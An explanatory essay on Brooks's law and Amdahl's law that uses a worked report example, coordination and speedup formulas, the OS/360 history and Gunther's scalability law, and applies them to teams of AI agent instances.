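# Brooks's law and Amdahl's law as limits on adding workers to cognitive tasks

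## Three reasons why more workers may not finish sooner

Brooks's law and Amdahl's law describe how far extra workers can shorten a job. Amdahl's law, which goes back to a conference paper by the IBM computer architect Gene Amdahl (1967), is that the part of a job that has to run in sequence caps the gain from any number of parallel processors. Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", as Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Researchers now apply both laws to groups of AI programs.

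Adding workers may not finish a job sooner for three reasons: some steps must wait for others, newcomers need teaching, and workers who share a job have to keep their parts consistent with one another. Amdahl's law concerns only the first reason. Brooks's law rests mainly on the other two, though Brooks also discussed work that has to happen in order. The three are hard to tell apart in a real project, so it helps to start with a job small enough to time by hand.

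### One report in five steps

Take a report with three chapters. An author working alone needs 40 hours:

- 4 hours for the outline
- 12 hours for chapter one
- 10 hours for chapter two
- 10 hours for chapter three
- 4 hours for a final edit of the whole text

A diagram of this would have the outline on the left, the edit on the right, and the three chapters stacked between them. Arrows run from the outline to each chapter and from each chapter to the edit. An arrow means that the step it points to cannot start until the step it comes from ends. No arrow joins one chapter to another, so three authors can write them at the same time.

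*Completion time* is the calendar time from the start of a task to its end, which is 40 hours for the lone author. *Speedup* is the completion time with one worker divided by the completion time with n workers. With two authors, one writes chapter one while the other writes chapters two and three, and the report takes 4 + 20 + 4 = 28 hours, a speedup of about 1.4. With three authors, it takes 4 + 12 + 4 = 20 hours, a speedup of 2. Adding more authors does not reduce the time further as long as each chapter has a single writer.

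The reason is the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Here it runs through the outline, chapter one and the edit, and lasts 20 hours. The term comes from Kelley and Walker's *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959), which describes a method they developed for planning engineering projects at the chemical company DuPont. They called a job critical if the time available for it equals the time it takes, so that any delay in it delays the whole project. A two-hour delay in chapter one therefore makes the report two hours late, but the same delay in chapter two does not, because chapter two takes 10 hours and has 12 available.

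The diagram also shows what limits the possible speedup. The UT Austin lecture *Parallel Computing* shows that speedup cannot exceed the total work divided by the length of the critical path, however many workers there are. For the report, that limit is 40/20 = 2. Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, attributes the shortfall to insufficient parallelism, which even the best possible schedule cannot fix.

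Cutting the chapters into smaller pieces can shorten only the drafting. Suppose the 32 hours of drafting can be split without limit, while the outline and the edit each remain work for one person. Those two steps still take 8 hours, or 20% of the lone author's time. This 20% is the *serial share*, the fraction of one worker's completion time spent on steps that can't be divided or done simultaneously. No team can finish in under 8 hours, so the speedup never exceeds 5. This is the ceiling that Amdahl's law gives. UT Austin treats the law as a special case of the critical-path bound in which everything outside the serial part takes no time.

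The critical path is easy to confuse with the serial share. The critical path depends on how a job has actually been divided, so an editor who splits chapter one between two authors shortens the path at once. The serial share is the work that would still have to be done in sequence even if the job were divided as finely as possible. People often stop dividing a job well before that point, sometimes for mundane reasons. Kelley and Walker mention a job that could in principle occupy ten men but has room for only five.

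### Training and coordination

Real co-authors need time to learn what the work requires and to talk to each other, which the example so far has left out.

*Training* is the work of bringing a new worker up to date, including the teacher's hours. Suppose two colleagues join the author at hour 4, once the outline exists, and all three spend 3 hours going through the sources and the purpose of the report. The briefing takes 9 hours of work in total, and the report is finished in 23 hours instead of 20. The author would need 40 hours alone, so adding the colleagues is still well worth it.

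Now suppose the author has worked alone until hour 30, with 6 hours of chapter three and the edit still to do, and one colleague offers to take half of what remains of the chapter. If the colleague needed no briefing, the report would be ready at hour 37. With the same 3-hour briefing, it is ready at hour 40, when the author would have finished alone. If the briefing takes 4 hours, the help delays the report. Briefing a colleague takes no longer at hour 30 than at hour 4, but by then little work is left to divide. Brooks gives a similar example in *The Mythical Man-Month*, using months instead of hours. In the book, the training burden grows in proportion to the number of workers, because each worker has to learn the job.

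*Coordination overhead* is the work of communicating, dividing tasks, merging results and repairing conflicts. Brooks pointed out that if every part of the job must agree with every other part, n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three workers and 45 for ten. If each pair of authors needs half an hour to settle their terms and remove overlaps, three authors spend an hour each and ten spend four and a half hours each. The ten spend 45 hours in total, more than the lone author needed to write the entire report.

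The table gives the completion time in hours under three sets of assumptions, leaving training cost aside.

| Authors | Each chapter has one writer | Drafting divides freely | Drafting divides freely, and each pair talks for half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 28 | 24 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 20 | 12 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 11.2 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 9.6 | 19.1 |

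When drafting can be divided freely and nobody needs to talk, each extra author helps less than the last, but none slows the work. When conversations are included, the finishing time falls and then rises as authors are added. Eight authors are the fastest, and twenty take nearly as long as three. The half hour is arbitrary, and a different figure would move the turning point. Many real teams also manage without a conversation between every pair. Still, if everybody starts together and already knows the job, a larger team can be slower than a smaller one only because of overhead that grows with team size, not because some work must be done in sequence.

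Computers also lose time to coordination. Amdahl's law leaves this loss out, but in his 1967 paper Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing one memory would deliver about 1.8 times the performance of one, because each would sometimes delay the other's access.

Finding out why a large team finished no sooner than a small one requires looking at what the workers were doing, because the completion time alone does not reveal the cause. If authors are waiting for the outline, the delay comes from work that must be done in sequence. If the most experienced author has stopped writing to explain the work, the delay comes from training. If everyone is busy with meetings or rewriting each other's pages, the delay comes from coordination.

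### Completion time and throughput

If the ten authors each write a separate report, they finish ten reports in 40 hours, without briefings, meetings or waiting. Their *throughput*, the amount of work finished per unit of time across all tasks, is ten times that of a single author, but each report still takes 40 hours.

The same ten authors working on a single report would take 20 hours if each chapter has one writer, or 11.2 hours if drafting can be divided freely and they don't need to communicate. To finish ten times sooner, they would need to take only 4 hours, but the outline alone takes that long. Ten workers can therefore do ten times as much in a week without being able to finish any particular piece of work ten times sooner.

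MIT OpenCourseWare's *Performance Measures* (2017) illustrates this difference with laundry. A washer takes 30 minutes and a dryer takes 60, so doing one load at a time produces a clean load every 90 minutes. Washing the next load while the previous one dries produces a load every 60 minutes, but each load then takes 120 minutes because it has to wait for the dryer. With a second dryer, a load comes out every 30 minutes, which is three times the original throughput, but each load still takes 90 minutes, the same as when loads were done one at a time.

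*Performance*, a set of lecture slides from Washington University in St. Louis, compares a car with a bus that carries four times as many passengers per hour but takes three times as long to make the trip. The slides recommend parallel work for increasing throughput, not for reducing latency, or completion time. That rule is too blunt for the report, since three authors do halve its completion time, but throughput is the easier of the two to improve.

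Whether higher throughput means an earlier finish depends largely on what counts as the task. If a publisher wants a series of ten unrelated volumes, ten authors can finish it in 40 hours instead of 400, so the gain in throughput is also a tenfold speedup for the series as a whole. If each volume can't be started until the previous one is complete, ten authors still need 400 hours, and nine of them are idle at any moment. Output per week therefore doesn't show when a given result will arrive unless one also knows how the pieces of work depend on each other. Forecasts about large numbers of AI researchers likewise depend heavily on whether research is more like the unrelated volumes or the dependent ones.

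### AI instances and agent teams

An *AI instance* is one running copy of an AI model. Each instance has its own working context, which consists of the instructions, files and earlier messages it can currently use. A company can run many instances of one model at once. They have the same abilities, but each has read different things since it started. An *agent team* is several AI instances that work on one task and exchange messages or files. A *worker* is a person or an AI instance that does part of a task.

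Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the AI company's documentation for a feature of its coding tool, gives a concrete case. One instance leads. It breaks the job into a shared list of tasks and writes starting instructions for its teammates, which then pick up tasks and send each other messages. All three obstacles turn up in the design:

- A teammate cannot claim a task until the tasks on which it depends are complete.
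- A new teammate loads the project's standing files and the lead's instructions, but not the lead's conversation so far. Whatever the lead has learned along the way, it has to write down.
- More teammates mean more communication and more chances of conflict. Anthropic suggests starting with three to five, and prefers a single session for sequential work or for edits to the same file.

This is a maker's advice to its customers and comes without measurements. Still, it would be odd advice if the obstacles had simply vanished.

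The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of a research tool that works much like the report example. One instance plans the work, several others search for information at the same time, and the planner then receives their condensed findings. Only the searching runs in parallel. Designers of such tools also reason explicitly about the critical path. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces instructions that tell a lead agent to first identify the steps that block everything else, usually do those itself, and hand side tasks to other instances.

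Neither law necessarily holds for AI instances. Amdahl wrote about processors and Brooks about people, and an AI instance is neither. It has identical copies, as a processor does, but it works from ordinary language and can misunderstand it, as a person can. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) quotes Brooks and tests Amdahl's law on teams of up to five instances, but is careful about how far it applies such ideas to language models. Theories of distributed computing (many machines working on one job) usually assume fixed message formats and well-defined failures. Language models exchange messages that can be ambiguous, and their errors are often errors of meaning. On this view, the old laws supply predictions that need to be tested by experiment.

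Such experiments need to measure completion time, but not all of them do. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it for three coding agents and found that letting the agents start parallel helpers lengthened the mean completion time in 14 of 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) apply Brooks's argument to teams of 1 to 32 agents, but their scaling experiment counts tokens per agent (tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). A team that uses few tokens can still be slow. The structured team that they then propose used about as many tokens as the systems they compared it with, but took longer to finish.

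## The case that adding people delays late work

Brooks drew his law from a project he had run. In 1964 he became manager of Operating System/360, the software for a family of computers with which IBM meant to replace its entire product line. Thomas Watson Jr., then head of IBM, recalled that hundreds of programmers had to write millions of lines of code and that nobody had tackled so complex a programming job before (quoted in Boyer, *The 360 Revolution*, 2004). At the peak more than 1,000 people worked on the system, including clerks and secretaries, and Brooks puts the total effort from 1963 to 1966 at roughly 5,000 man-years. The software came out late, took more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and performed badly until several releases after the first. In 1962 IBM had expected to spend $675 million on developing and manufacturing the whole computer family, but it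 spent closer to $5 billion. According to the Computer History Museum, Brooks wrote *The Mythical Man-Month* to answer Watson's question about why programming was so hard to manage.

### Four curves of time against workers

*The Mythical Man-Month* is named after a unit of work, the amount one person does in one month. Managers estimated jobs in this unit and treated people and months as interchangeable, so that a job of 12 man-months could take three people four months or twelve people one. Brooks accepts that the cost is the same either way, since the total pay is the same, but he argues that progress does not follow the same rule. How much adding people shortens a job depends on the kind of task, which he illustrates with four curves of completion time against the number of workers.

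If workers can divide a task and never need to talk, as in reaping wheat or picking cotton, ten people take a tenth of the time one person would. Adding people saves no time when each step has to wait for the one before, as in Brooks's example of pregnancy. He puts many software tasks in the same class because in debugging, one error often hides the next.

The third curve describes work that people can divide but have to discuss. It falls more slowly than the first and always stays above it. The fourth describes work whose parts all affect one another. This curve falls and then rises, because communication eventually takes more time than dividing the work saves. Brooks places software construction in this last group. He does not fit any of the four curves to data.

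### Why communication costs more than training

Brooks splits the added burden into training and what he calls intercommunication. Training covers the technology, goals, overall strategy and plan of work, and the total effort it takes grows only in proportion to the number of people.

Training time alone can't make a larger team slower if everybody starts together. Suppose a job contains W worker-days of work and each of n workers first needs t worker-days of training. The total is W + nt, so n workers who share it finish in W/n + t days. Adding workers brings this figure down towards t, as in Brooks's third curve. Training causes a delay only when people arrive partway through and take experienced colleagues away from their own work.

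Communication grows faster, in proportion to the number of pairs among n workers, n(n − 1)/2. Some questions also need three or more people to discuss them together, and Brooks points out that n workers can form almost 2ⁿ different groups. For ten workers, that is 1,013 groups of two or more. No project convenes them all, so this number is an upper limit and a poor guide to how much effort a real team spends on communication.

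On the operating system project, filing updated documents took up a noticeable part of each programmer's working day. The managers had decided that every programmer should have a copy of all the project's documents. Within six months the set was about five feet thick, and each programmer had to file some 150 changed pages a day by hand until the project switched to microfiche. The computer scientist David Parnas had proposed instead that programmers see only how other people's parts connect to theirs. Brooks called this a recipe for disaster, but he withdrew that judgement twenty years later.

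Brooks cites measurements by Joel Aron, a manager at IBM, who compared nine large systems. Programmers produced about 10,000 instructions per man-year when they had very few interactions with one another, 5,000 when they had some, and 1,500 when they had many. This nearly sevenfold gap fits the argument well, but systems with many interacting parts are also harder to design, even for one person, so Aron's figures can't separate the effect of interactions between programmers from that of harder design. In an extract from *The Mythical Man-Month* in the magazine *Datamation* (December 1974), Brooks sees the same difficulty in data from Bell Telephone Laboratories, where programmers wrote about 600 words of finished code per man-year on control programs and about 2,200 on language translators. He asks, but doesn't answer, whether the control programs needed more people because they were more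 complicated, or grew more complicated because more people worked on them.

### A model with a best team size

Brooks wrote no equation for his fourth curve, but his description comes close to one. The following is a reconstruction. Let W be the work in the job itself, in worker-days, and let c be the work that each pair of workers spends on keeping their parts consistent, counting the time of both. A team of n then has W + cn(n − 1)/2 worker-days to get through. If the members share this load evenly and nobody waits for anybody else, dividing by n gives the completion time:

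T(n) = W/n + c(n − 1)/2

The first term shrinks as the team grows, and the second rises by c/2 with every extra person. Setting the derivative, −W/n² + c/2, to zero gives n² = 2W/c, so a team of √(2W/c) people finishes soonest.

If a job takes 100 worker-days and each pair of workers also spends half a worker-day coordinating, a quarter of a day for each partner, the team that finishes soonest has √400 = 20 workers.

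| Workers | Days on the job itself | Days on coordination | Completion time in days | Total worker-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 105 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 122.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.75 | 9.75 | 195 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 9.75 | 12.25 | 490 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 19.75 | 21 | 1,680 |

A team of 10 and a team of 40 finish on the same day, but the larger team uses four times as much labour. Even the fastest team, with 20 members, spends nearly half its effort on coordination and achieves a speedup of only about 10. Completion time also changes little near that size. Doubling the team from 10 to 20 saves two and a half days but uses 72.5 more worker-days, so a team well below the fastest size is often the sensible choice.

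For the report with three chapters, which takes 32 hours of drafting and one hour of work per pair of authors (half an hour each), the same formula gives √64 = 8. This is also the team size with the shortest time in the earlier table.

The best team size grows with the square root of the job's size, so a job four times as large supports a team only twice as large and takes about twice as long. Cutting the coordination time per pair to a quarter also doubles the best team size, to 40, and shortens the original job to 4.9 days.

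All of this depends on every worker coordinating with every other. If each worker instead coordinates with only four neighbours, however large the team becomes, coordination adds one day to the schedule at any team size above four, and the curve never turns upward. Communication produces Brooks's fourth curve only if the number of contacts per person keeps growing with the team.

### People who arrive late

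The formula doesn't yet yield Brooks's law, because it compares teams whose members all start on the first day. In the example, a team of ten would have done better had it started with fifteen. Brooks's law is about people who join a job already under way, so it is useful to add a second part to the reconstruction that covers them.

Suppose n workers have R worker-days of work left and would finish in R/n days. Adding one person creates V worker-days of extra work, including the newcomer's learning, the teacher's time, the new conversations and any finished work that the team has to redo. The enlarged team needs (R + V)/(n + 1) days, which is less than R/n only if V is less than R/n. A newcomer therefore speeds up the project only if the extra work, in worker-days, is less than the number of days the project had left.

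Somebody who joins ten days before the end can contribute only about ten days' work. The colleague who joined the report at hour 30 was exactly at the break-even point, because six hours of drafting remained and the three-hour briefing took six hours of work, three from each author.

The condition also determines when adding a worker starts to delay a project. The time left shrinks towards zero while the work a newcomer creates does not, so Brooks's law eventually becomes true of every project. In the example, a newcomer to a team of ten has ten colleagues to deal with, which takes 5 worker-days. If training takes another 5, the turning point comes ten days before the end. If training takes 40, it comes 45 days before the end. The practical dispute is over how early this point comes.

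### Brooks's example of a project one month behind

Brooks gives an example in *The Mythical Man-Month*. Three men have four months to finish a job estimated at 12 man-months, with a milestone at the end of each month. They reach the first milestone only at the end of the second month. If the planners misjudged only that first part, 9 man-months of work remain. A manager who insists on the original date has two months left, calculates that the work needs four and a half men, and adds two.

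One of the three experienced men has to train the newcomers. Brooks supposes that this takes a month, so training uses 3 man-months that were not in the estimate. During the third month the other two men complete 2 of the 9 man-months of work. Five trained people then need 1.4 months to complete the remaining 7. If training is the only overhead counted, the project finishes at about 4.4 months. The original three would have needed three months for the 9 man-months and finished at month 5. Adding people therefore saves more than half a month, though the project still misses its deadline.

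Brooks nevertheless concludes that the product will be just as late as it would have been without the two men, because he adds two further sources of extra work. The team has to redivide a three-part task into five parts, which wastes some finished work, and system testing takes longer. Under the condition for newcomers, with three months left, each of the two can create up to 3 man-months of extra work before the gain disappears, or 6 in total. Training accounts for 3 of these, so redivision and testing must account for the other 3, which is half the effort the team had spent by the time the newcomers arrived. Such a loss is possible in a tightly connected design, but Brooks asserts it without measuring it. A caption in the *Datamation* extract from *The Mythical Man-Month* wrongly attributes the whole delay to the month of training, which accounts for only 3 of the 6 man-months needed to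 cancel the gain.

He also calculates that, allowing for training alone, the manager would have to add four men instead of two to meet the original date. The figure is right if one man can train four, because 7 man-months remain after the third month and seven people can finish them in one. So by Brooks's own reckoning, training doesn't stop a manager from meeting the date with enough extra staff. He objects that a team of seven differs in kind from a team of three and needs a different organisation and division of the work.

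A more pessimistic assumption about the missed milestone is that every part of the job will take twice as long as planned. Then 18 man-months remain and the manager adds six men. Brooks leaves this calculation to the reader as an exercise, and the result doesn't support his law. If one experienced man spends a month teaching, the nine finish at about 4.8 months. Even if all three experienced men stop work for that month to teach, the project ends at month 5, while the three alone would need until month 8. With a single teacher, the new men would have to cause another 29 man-months of extra work or lost time to cancel their benefit, which is more than the 24 man-months the whole job requires under the corrected estimate.

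Brooks writes that the product would without doubt be poorer and arrive later than if the original three had finished it alone. He is thinking partly of managers who add people more than once. At the end of the third month a milestone is still unmet despite the new staff, so they add more people, who also need training and a new division of the work. He compares this to fighting a fire with gasoline. Repeated additions could certainly use up a large saving, but his example includes no figures for them.

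### Why trouble shows up when help is least useful

Brooks's stronger argument is that delays often become apparent only during testing, the part of the schedule whose steps he thinks most need to be done in order. His rule of thumb assigns a third of a software schedule to planning, a sixth to coding, and half to testing, with a quarter for the components and a first version of the system and a quarter for the complete system. Few of the conventionally planned projects he examined had set aside half the schedule for testing, but most ended up spending that much on it. Many were on time until system testing began.

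Under his rule, a twelve-month project enters full system testing after the ninth month. If a manager first learns of a delay at that stage, new staff have little time to make up for the time spent training them. The remaining work is also the hardest to divide, and coding, where extra people would be easiest to use, is long over. The example with the missed milestone is more favorable to adding people, because the warning comes halfway through the original schedule and the remaining work divides freely among five, seven or nine people.

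When a project slips, Brooks prefers two alternatives to adding people. One is to reschedule with enough extra time that the team won't have to do so again. The other is to openly reduce the task, which he thinks gets cut anyway when a team under pressure designs hastily and tests incompletely. Both alternatives have drawbacks. Customers may be waiting for the software, and he grants that trimming the task may be the only feasible choice when delay is very expensive.

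### How far Brooks meant the law to go

Brooks introduces the law in *The Mythical Man-Month* with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously", then states the limits more carefully. The number of months a project needs depends on its sequential constraints, so its critical path sets the shortest possible schedule. The maximum number of people who can usefully work on it depends on how many independent subtasks it has.

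This version allows for late additions that help. If a project has more independent subtasks than people, and enough time left for newcomers to contribute more work than their training takes up, Brooks's argument gives no reason to expect a delay. This version also corrects the pairwise communication model, in which work can be divided without limit. If the job of 100 worker-days consists of twelve equal indivisible parts, a thirteenth worker has nothing to do. Twelve workers take about 11.1 days, and the theoretical minimum of 9.75 days with twenty workers can't be reached.

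Brooks adds that a manager can always plan for fewer people and more months, at the risk that the product will be obsolete when it arrives, but can't make a workable schedule with more people and fewer months. His claim about using more people holds for a team that has already reached its maximum size, but for a smaller team it doesn't follow from what he says about constraints and subtasks.

Brooks also cites V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who thought that a large project could grow by 30 percent a year and that faster growth would strain the informal structure through which its members communicate. At that pace a team takes more than two and a half years to double. Fernando Corbató of MIT, whom Brooks cites as well, expected a long project to lose and replace 20 percent of its people every year. A team of a hundred would then have to train twenty newcomers a year just to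 stay the same size, so a long project has to keep training people even when nobody is trying to speed it up.

### The surgical team

Brooks argues that a small team of excellent programmers would be too slow to build a very large system, even though it needs less coordination. He cites measurements by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, who found that the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst. He imagines ten first-rate people building Operating System/360, and assumes that they are seven times as productive as mediocre programmers and gain another factor of seven because a small team communicates less. The project's 5,000 man-years of work would still take them 5,000/(10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years.

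His remedy comes from Harlan Mills, a colleague at IBM, who proposed giving each segment of a large job to a team of ten organised like a surgical team, with one person doing the main work and the rest supporting that person. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, the surgeon designs the program, writes and tests the code, and writes the documentation. A copilot, less experienced, knows all the code, debates the design and represents the team in discussions with other teams. An administrator manages money, staff and space, an editor reworks the documentation, and each has a secretary. A clerk keeps the records and every version of the program. The remaining three are a toolsmith who maintains the team's software tools, a tester who devises test cases, and a "language lawyer" who knows the finer points of the programming language.

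Two programmers in an ordinary team split the program between them, so they have to agree on how the halves fit together and negotiate over shared resources such as memory. In Brooks's surgical team, the surgeon and the copilot both know the whole program, and the surgeon settles disagreements. They avoid most of the negotiation because the design isn't divided between them.

Anderson (1999), in *The Mythical Man-Month (Part 1)*, a set of university lecture slides, counts at most 13 lines of communication in a surgical team, compared with 45 among ten equals. The difference is greater for 200 people. If everybody deals with everybody, they form 19,900 pairs, but if twenty surgeons settle matters on behalf of their teams, the surgeons form only 190. Adding 13 lines within each team brings the total to 450, which is still 44 times fewer than 19,900.

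The drawback of this arrangement is that only one person in ten, the "surgeon", writes the program, so a staff of 200 has just twenty people writing code. It is worthwhile only if the surgeons are exceptionally good and their assistants really do free their time. Brooks could point to one small trial that went extremely well, which F. T. Baker had described in an IBM journal. He acknowledges the large difference in scale between jobs of 20 or 30 man-years and one of 5,000.

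Twenty surgeons can also produce twenty programs that don't belong together. Brooks therefore wants a single architect, or a very small group, to specify everything the user will see and let others decide how to build it. He learned this from a mistake on Operating System/360. The manager of architecture had ten men and wanted ten months to write the specifications, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of the control program had 150 men, promised to do the job on time, and pointed out that his people would otherwise sit idle. Brooks gave the work to the 150. They finished three months late, no sooner than the ten had offered to, and their specifications were worse. He estimated that the inconsistencies in them added a year to debugging.

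Nobody can know how the ten would have done, and Brooks is recalling his own decision years later. Still, the episode is his most direct comparison of a small group with a large one on the same work, and nobody joined late. He came to believe that the idle 150 could have started on algorithms, table structures and tools from a rough idea of the specification, though they would still have had to wait for the architects before finishing.

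## The case that sequential steps cap the speedup

The wait that Brooks's 150 programmers would have faced illustrates a general argument that Amdahl made in his 1967 paper about computers. He disagreed with designers who held that the single computer had reached its limits and that progress would come only from connecting many computers.

### Amdahl's argument

The paper has one figure and no equation. It starts from a count of the instructions computers executed. About 40% went to what Amdahl called data management housekeeping rather than the calculation a user wanted, and that proportion had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. Amdahl thought the designers of a single-purpose machine might halve it but were highly unlikely to cut it to a third of its size.

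From this Amdahl inferred that a parallel machine could run at most five to seven times as fast as a sequential one. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If housekeeping falls to 20% of the original time and everything else takes no time at all, the machine is 1/0.20 = 5 times as fast. If housekeeping falls to a third of 40%, or about 13%, the machine is 7.5 times as fast. He concluded that effort put into parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

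Besides housekeeping, Amdahl pointed to the physical problems themselves, which tend to have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, and in which some effects spread faster than others. A machine that applies the same operation everywhere at once handles these irregularities badly, and he estimated the loss at a factor of roughly three to ten. He also made an argument about price, which depended on the computer market of the 1960s. In the data he used, a computer's performance grew with the square of its cost, so a buyer who spent twice as much on one machine got four times the performance.

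Wolfe (2015), in *Compilers and More*, calls the 40% figure much too conservative, because programmers have learned to write highly parallel programs and now get far larger speedups than Amdahl foresaw. Amdahl's forecast of "five to seven times" therefore failed. But people now use "Amdahl's law" to mean the inference that a program's sequential share puts a ceiling on its speedup, which doesn't depend on the 40% figure.

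### From a share to a ceiling

Suppose one worker needs one unit of time for a job, and let s be the serial share. If n workers divide the rest perfectly, they need s for the serial steps and (1 − s)/n for everything else. The speedup is therefore

speedup = 1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

As n grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, cites a 1972 article by W. Ware for this bound. He also writes the speedup as n/(1 + s(n − 1)), which multiplies the numerator and denominator by n.

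| Serial share | 10 workers | 1,000 workers | No limit on workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If a job takes one person 100 hours and 1% of it is serial, the serial part takes one hour. This makes little difference to a team of ten, which finishes in about 10.9 hours instead of 10. A team of 1,000 finishes in about 1.1 hours, but 999 of its members spend one of those hours waiting.

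Teams also reach half the maximum speedup with fewer workers than one might expect. They need (1 − s)/s workers, the number at which the divided work takes as long as the serial steps. That is nine workers for a serial share of 10% and 99 for a share of 1%.

Amdahl's advice about sequential speed follows from the same arithmetic. With a serial share of 10% and 1,000 workers, the speedup is 9.9. Adding another thousand workers would raise it to just under 10, while doing the serial steps twice as fast would raise it to 19.6. Amdahl thought a typical job had 25% housekeeping plus another 10% of operations that the problem forces into sequence. If these add up to a serial share of 35%, a machine with 32 arithmetic units, one of the designs he compared, would be only about 2.7 times as fast as a machine with one.

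Wolfe points out that Amdahl's law gives an upper limit on speedup, though people sometimes treat it as a prediction of performance. Coordination usually keeps real teams below that limit. The law also assumes identical workers and a job of fixed size, and J. L. Gustafson disputed the fixed-size assumption in 1988.

Another assumption is that extra workers don't change the total amount of work. Wolfe gives an exception in which two people search a telephone book for a number, one starting at the front and the other in the middle. If the number is the first entry of the second half, the second person finds it immediately and the speedup is enormous. Over many searches, the speedup averages two. Even in the lucky cases, though, the second person adds little, because a lone searcher who alternated between the two halves would have found the number almost as quickly.

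### Total work and the longest chain

Amdahl's formula splits a job into steps that occupy one worker while everybody else waits, and work that any number of people can share. Few jobs look like that. A more general bound uses the diagram of steps and arrows, and needs two numbers from it: the total work W, and the length L of the critical path. With n workers,

completion time ≥ the larger of W/n and L

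The W/n bound holds because n workers can do at most n hours of work in an hour. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, treat it as the basic constraint on parallel methods, none of which can take less time than the best sequential time divided by the number of processors. The L bound holds because steps on the critical path cannot overlap. W/n is the tighter limit when there are fewer than W/L workers, and L is the tighter limit when there are more.

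A team may take longer than the bound. For the three-chapter report (W = 40, L = 20), the bound for two authors is 20 hours, but they take 28 because three chapters don't divide evenly between them.

If nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start, the completion time is at most L + (W − L)/n, which is 30 hours for the two authors. Whenever someone has nothing to do, the team must already be working on every step that is ready, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. This can happen for at most L hours in total, and all n workers are busy the rest of the time. As long as training and coordination take no time, W and L together always determine the completion time to within a factor of two.

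A single serial share can be much further off. Suppose a publisher wants two novels translated, each with 50 chapters that take an hour apiece. To keep names and phrasing consistent, no one can start a chapter until the previous one in that novel is finished. The work totals 100 hours, and the critical path is 50 hours. Two translators can finish in 50 hours without either waiting for the other. A manager who looks for time when only one person can work finds none, sets the serial share to zero, and expects ten translators to be ten times as fast as one. They are only twice as fast, because at most two can work at once.

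The manager could instead calculate the serial share, s, from the disappointing speedup of 2 with ten workers, which gives 44%. With that share, the formula predicts a speedup of 1.4 for two translators, but they actually achieve 2, so no single value of s fits both team sizes.

Amdahl's formula can also underestimate the speedup. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, including 20 hours of clearing permissions, which one person must do one after another but can do while colleagues work on the rest. With a serial share of 20%, the formula gives five workers a speedup of 2.8. But if one of them clears permissions while the other four share the remaining 80 hours of work, the job takes 20 hours, a speedup of 5. The formula correctly caps the speedup at 5 but implies that only an unlimited team could reach it.

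Amdahl meant his speedup limit of five to seven to hold even if a separate processor did the housekeeping. He added that the rest of the job could then use a processor at most three to four times as fast as the housekeeping one. The figure of four corresponds to a job that is 20% housekeeping, since the remaining 80% is four times as much work.

### Gunther's extension

Under Amdahl's law, the worst that extra workers can do is nothing. In Brooks's account they can make matters worse. Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, combines the two in one formula, which he calls the universal scalability law:

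speedup = n/(1 + σ(n − 1) + κn(n − 1))

Here σ corresponds to the serial share, and if κ is zero the formula is Amdahl's. Gunther interprets σ as the delay from queueing for something that only one processor can use at a time. The κ term covers the delay from keeping copies of the same data consistent, and it grows with the number of pairs of processors. Searching a text in parallel involves neither delay. An online reservation system involves both, since many processes read and change the same records.

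The completion time, as a fraction of one worker's, is the reciprocal of the speedup, or (1 − σ)/n + σ + κ(n − 1). The first term falls as workers join and the last term rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best team size, n = √((1 − σ)/κ).

If 5% of the work is sequential (σ = 0.05), Amdahl's law caps the speedup at 20. Adding a coefficient of κ = 0.0001 for coordination between pairs of workers lowers the maximum speedup to 14.4, reached with about 97 workers (√9,500).

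| Workers | Speedup with σ only | Speedup with σ and κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| 97 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| 200 | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |

A thousand workers are slightly slower than ten. Team sizes whose product is 9,500 perform equally well, so 950 workers exactly match ten.

With ten workers, the two columns differ by less than 1%. Someone who fitted a smooth curve to measurements of teams of up to ten could easily miss κ and forecast a speedup of nearly 20 for a team of 1,000, when the actual speedup would be less than 7. The coefficients normally come from fitting the formula to measurements, so the forecast's reliability depends on the size of the largest team measured.

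Gunther compares the κ term with Brooks's law, with people in place of processors. The term matches the pairwise model of communication exactly when κ = c/(2W), where W is the size of the job in worker-days and c is the number of worker-days each pair spends on coordination. For the earlier job of 100 worker-days, κ is 0.0025, and with σ at zero the formula again gives 20 workers and 9.75 days. If 10% of that job is serial, the best team size falls only to 19, but the job takes about 19 days, so the speedup is roughly halved.

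Like the pairwise model, the formula captures Brooks's fourth curve but not his law about late projects, and it depends on every worker dealing with every other. Gunther argues that a formula of this form is both necessary and sufficient for modelling how computer systems scale. He assumes pairwise exchange, which is reasonable for processors sharing memory but much less obviously so for an organisation with managers.

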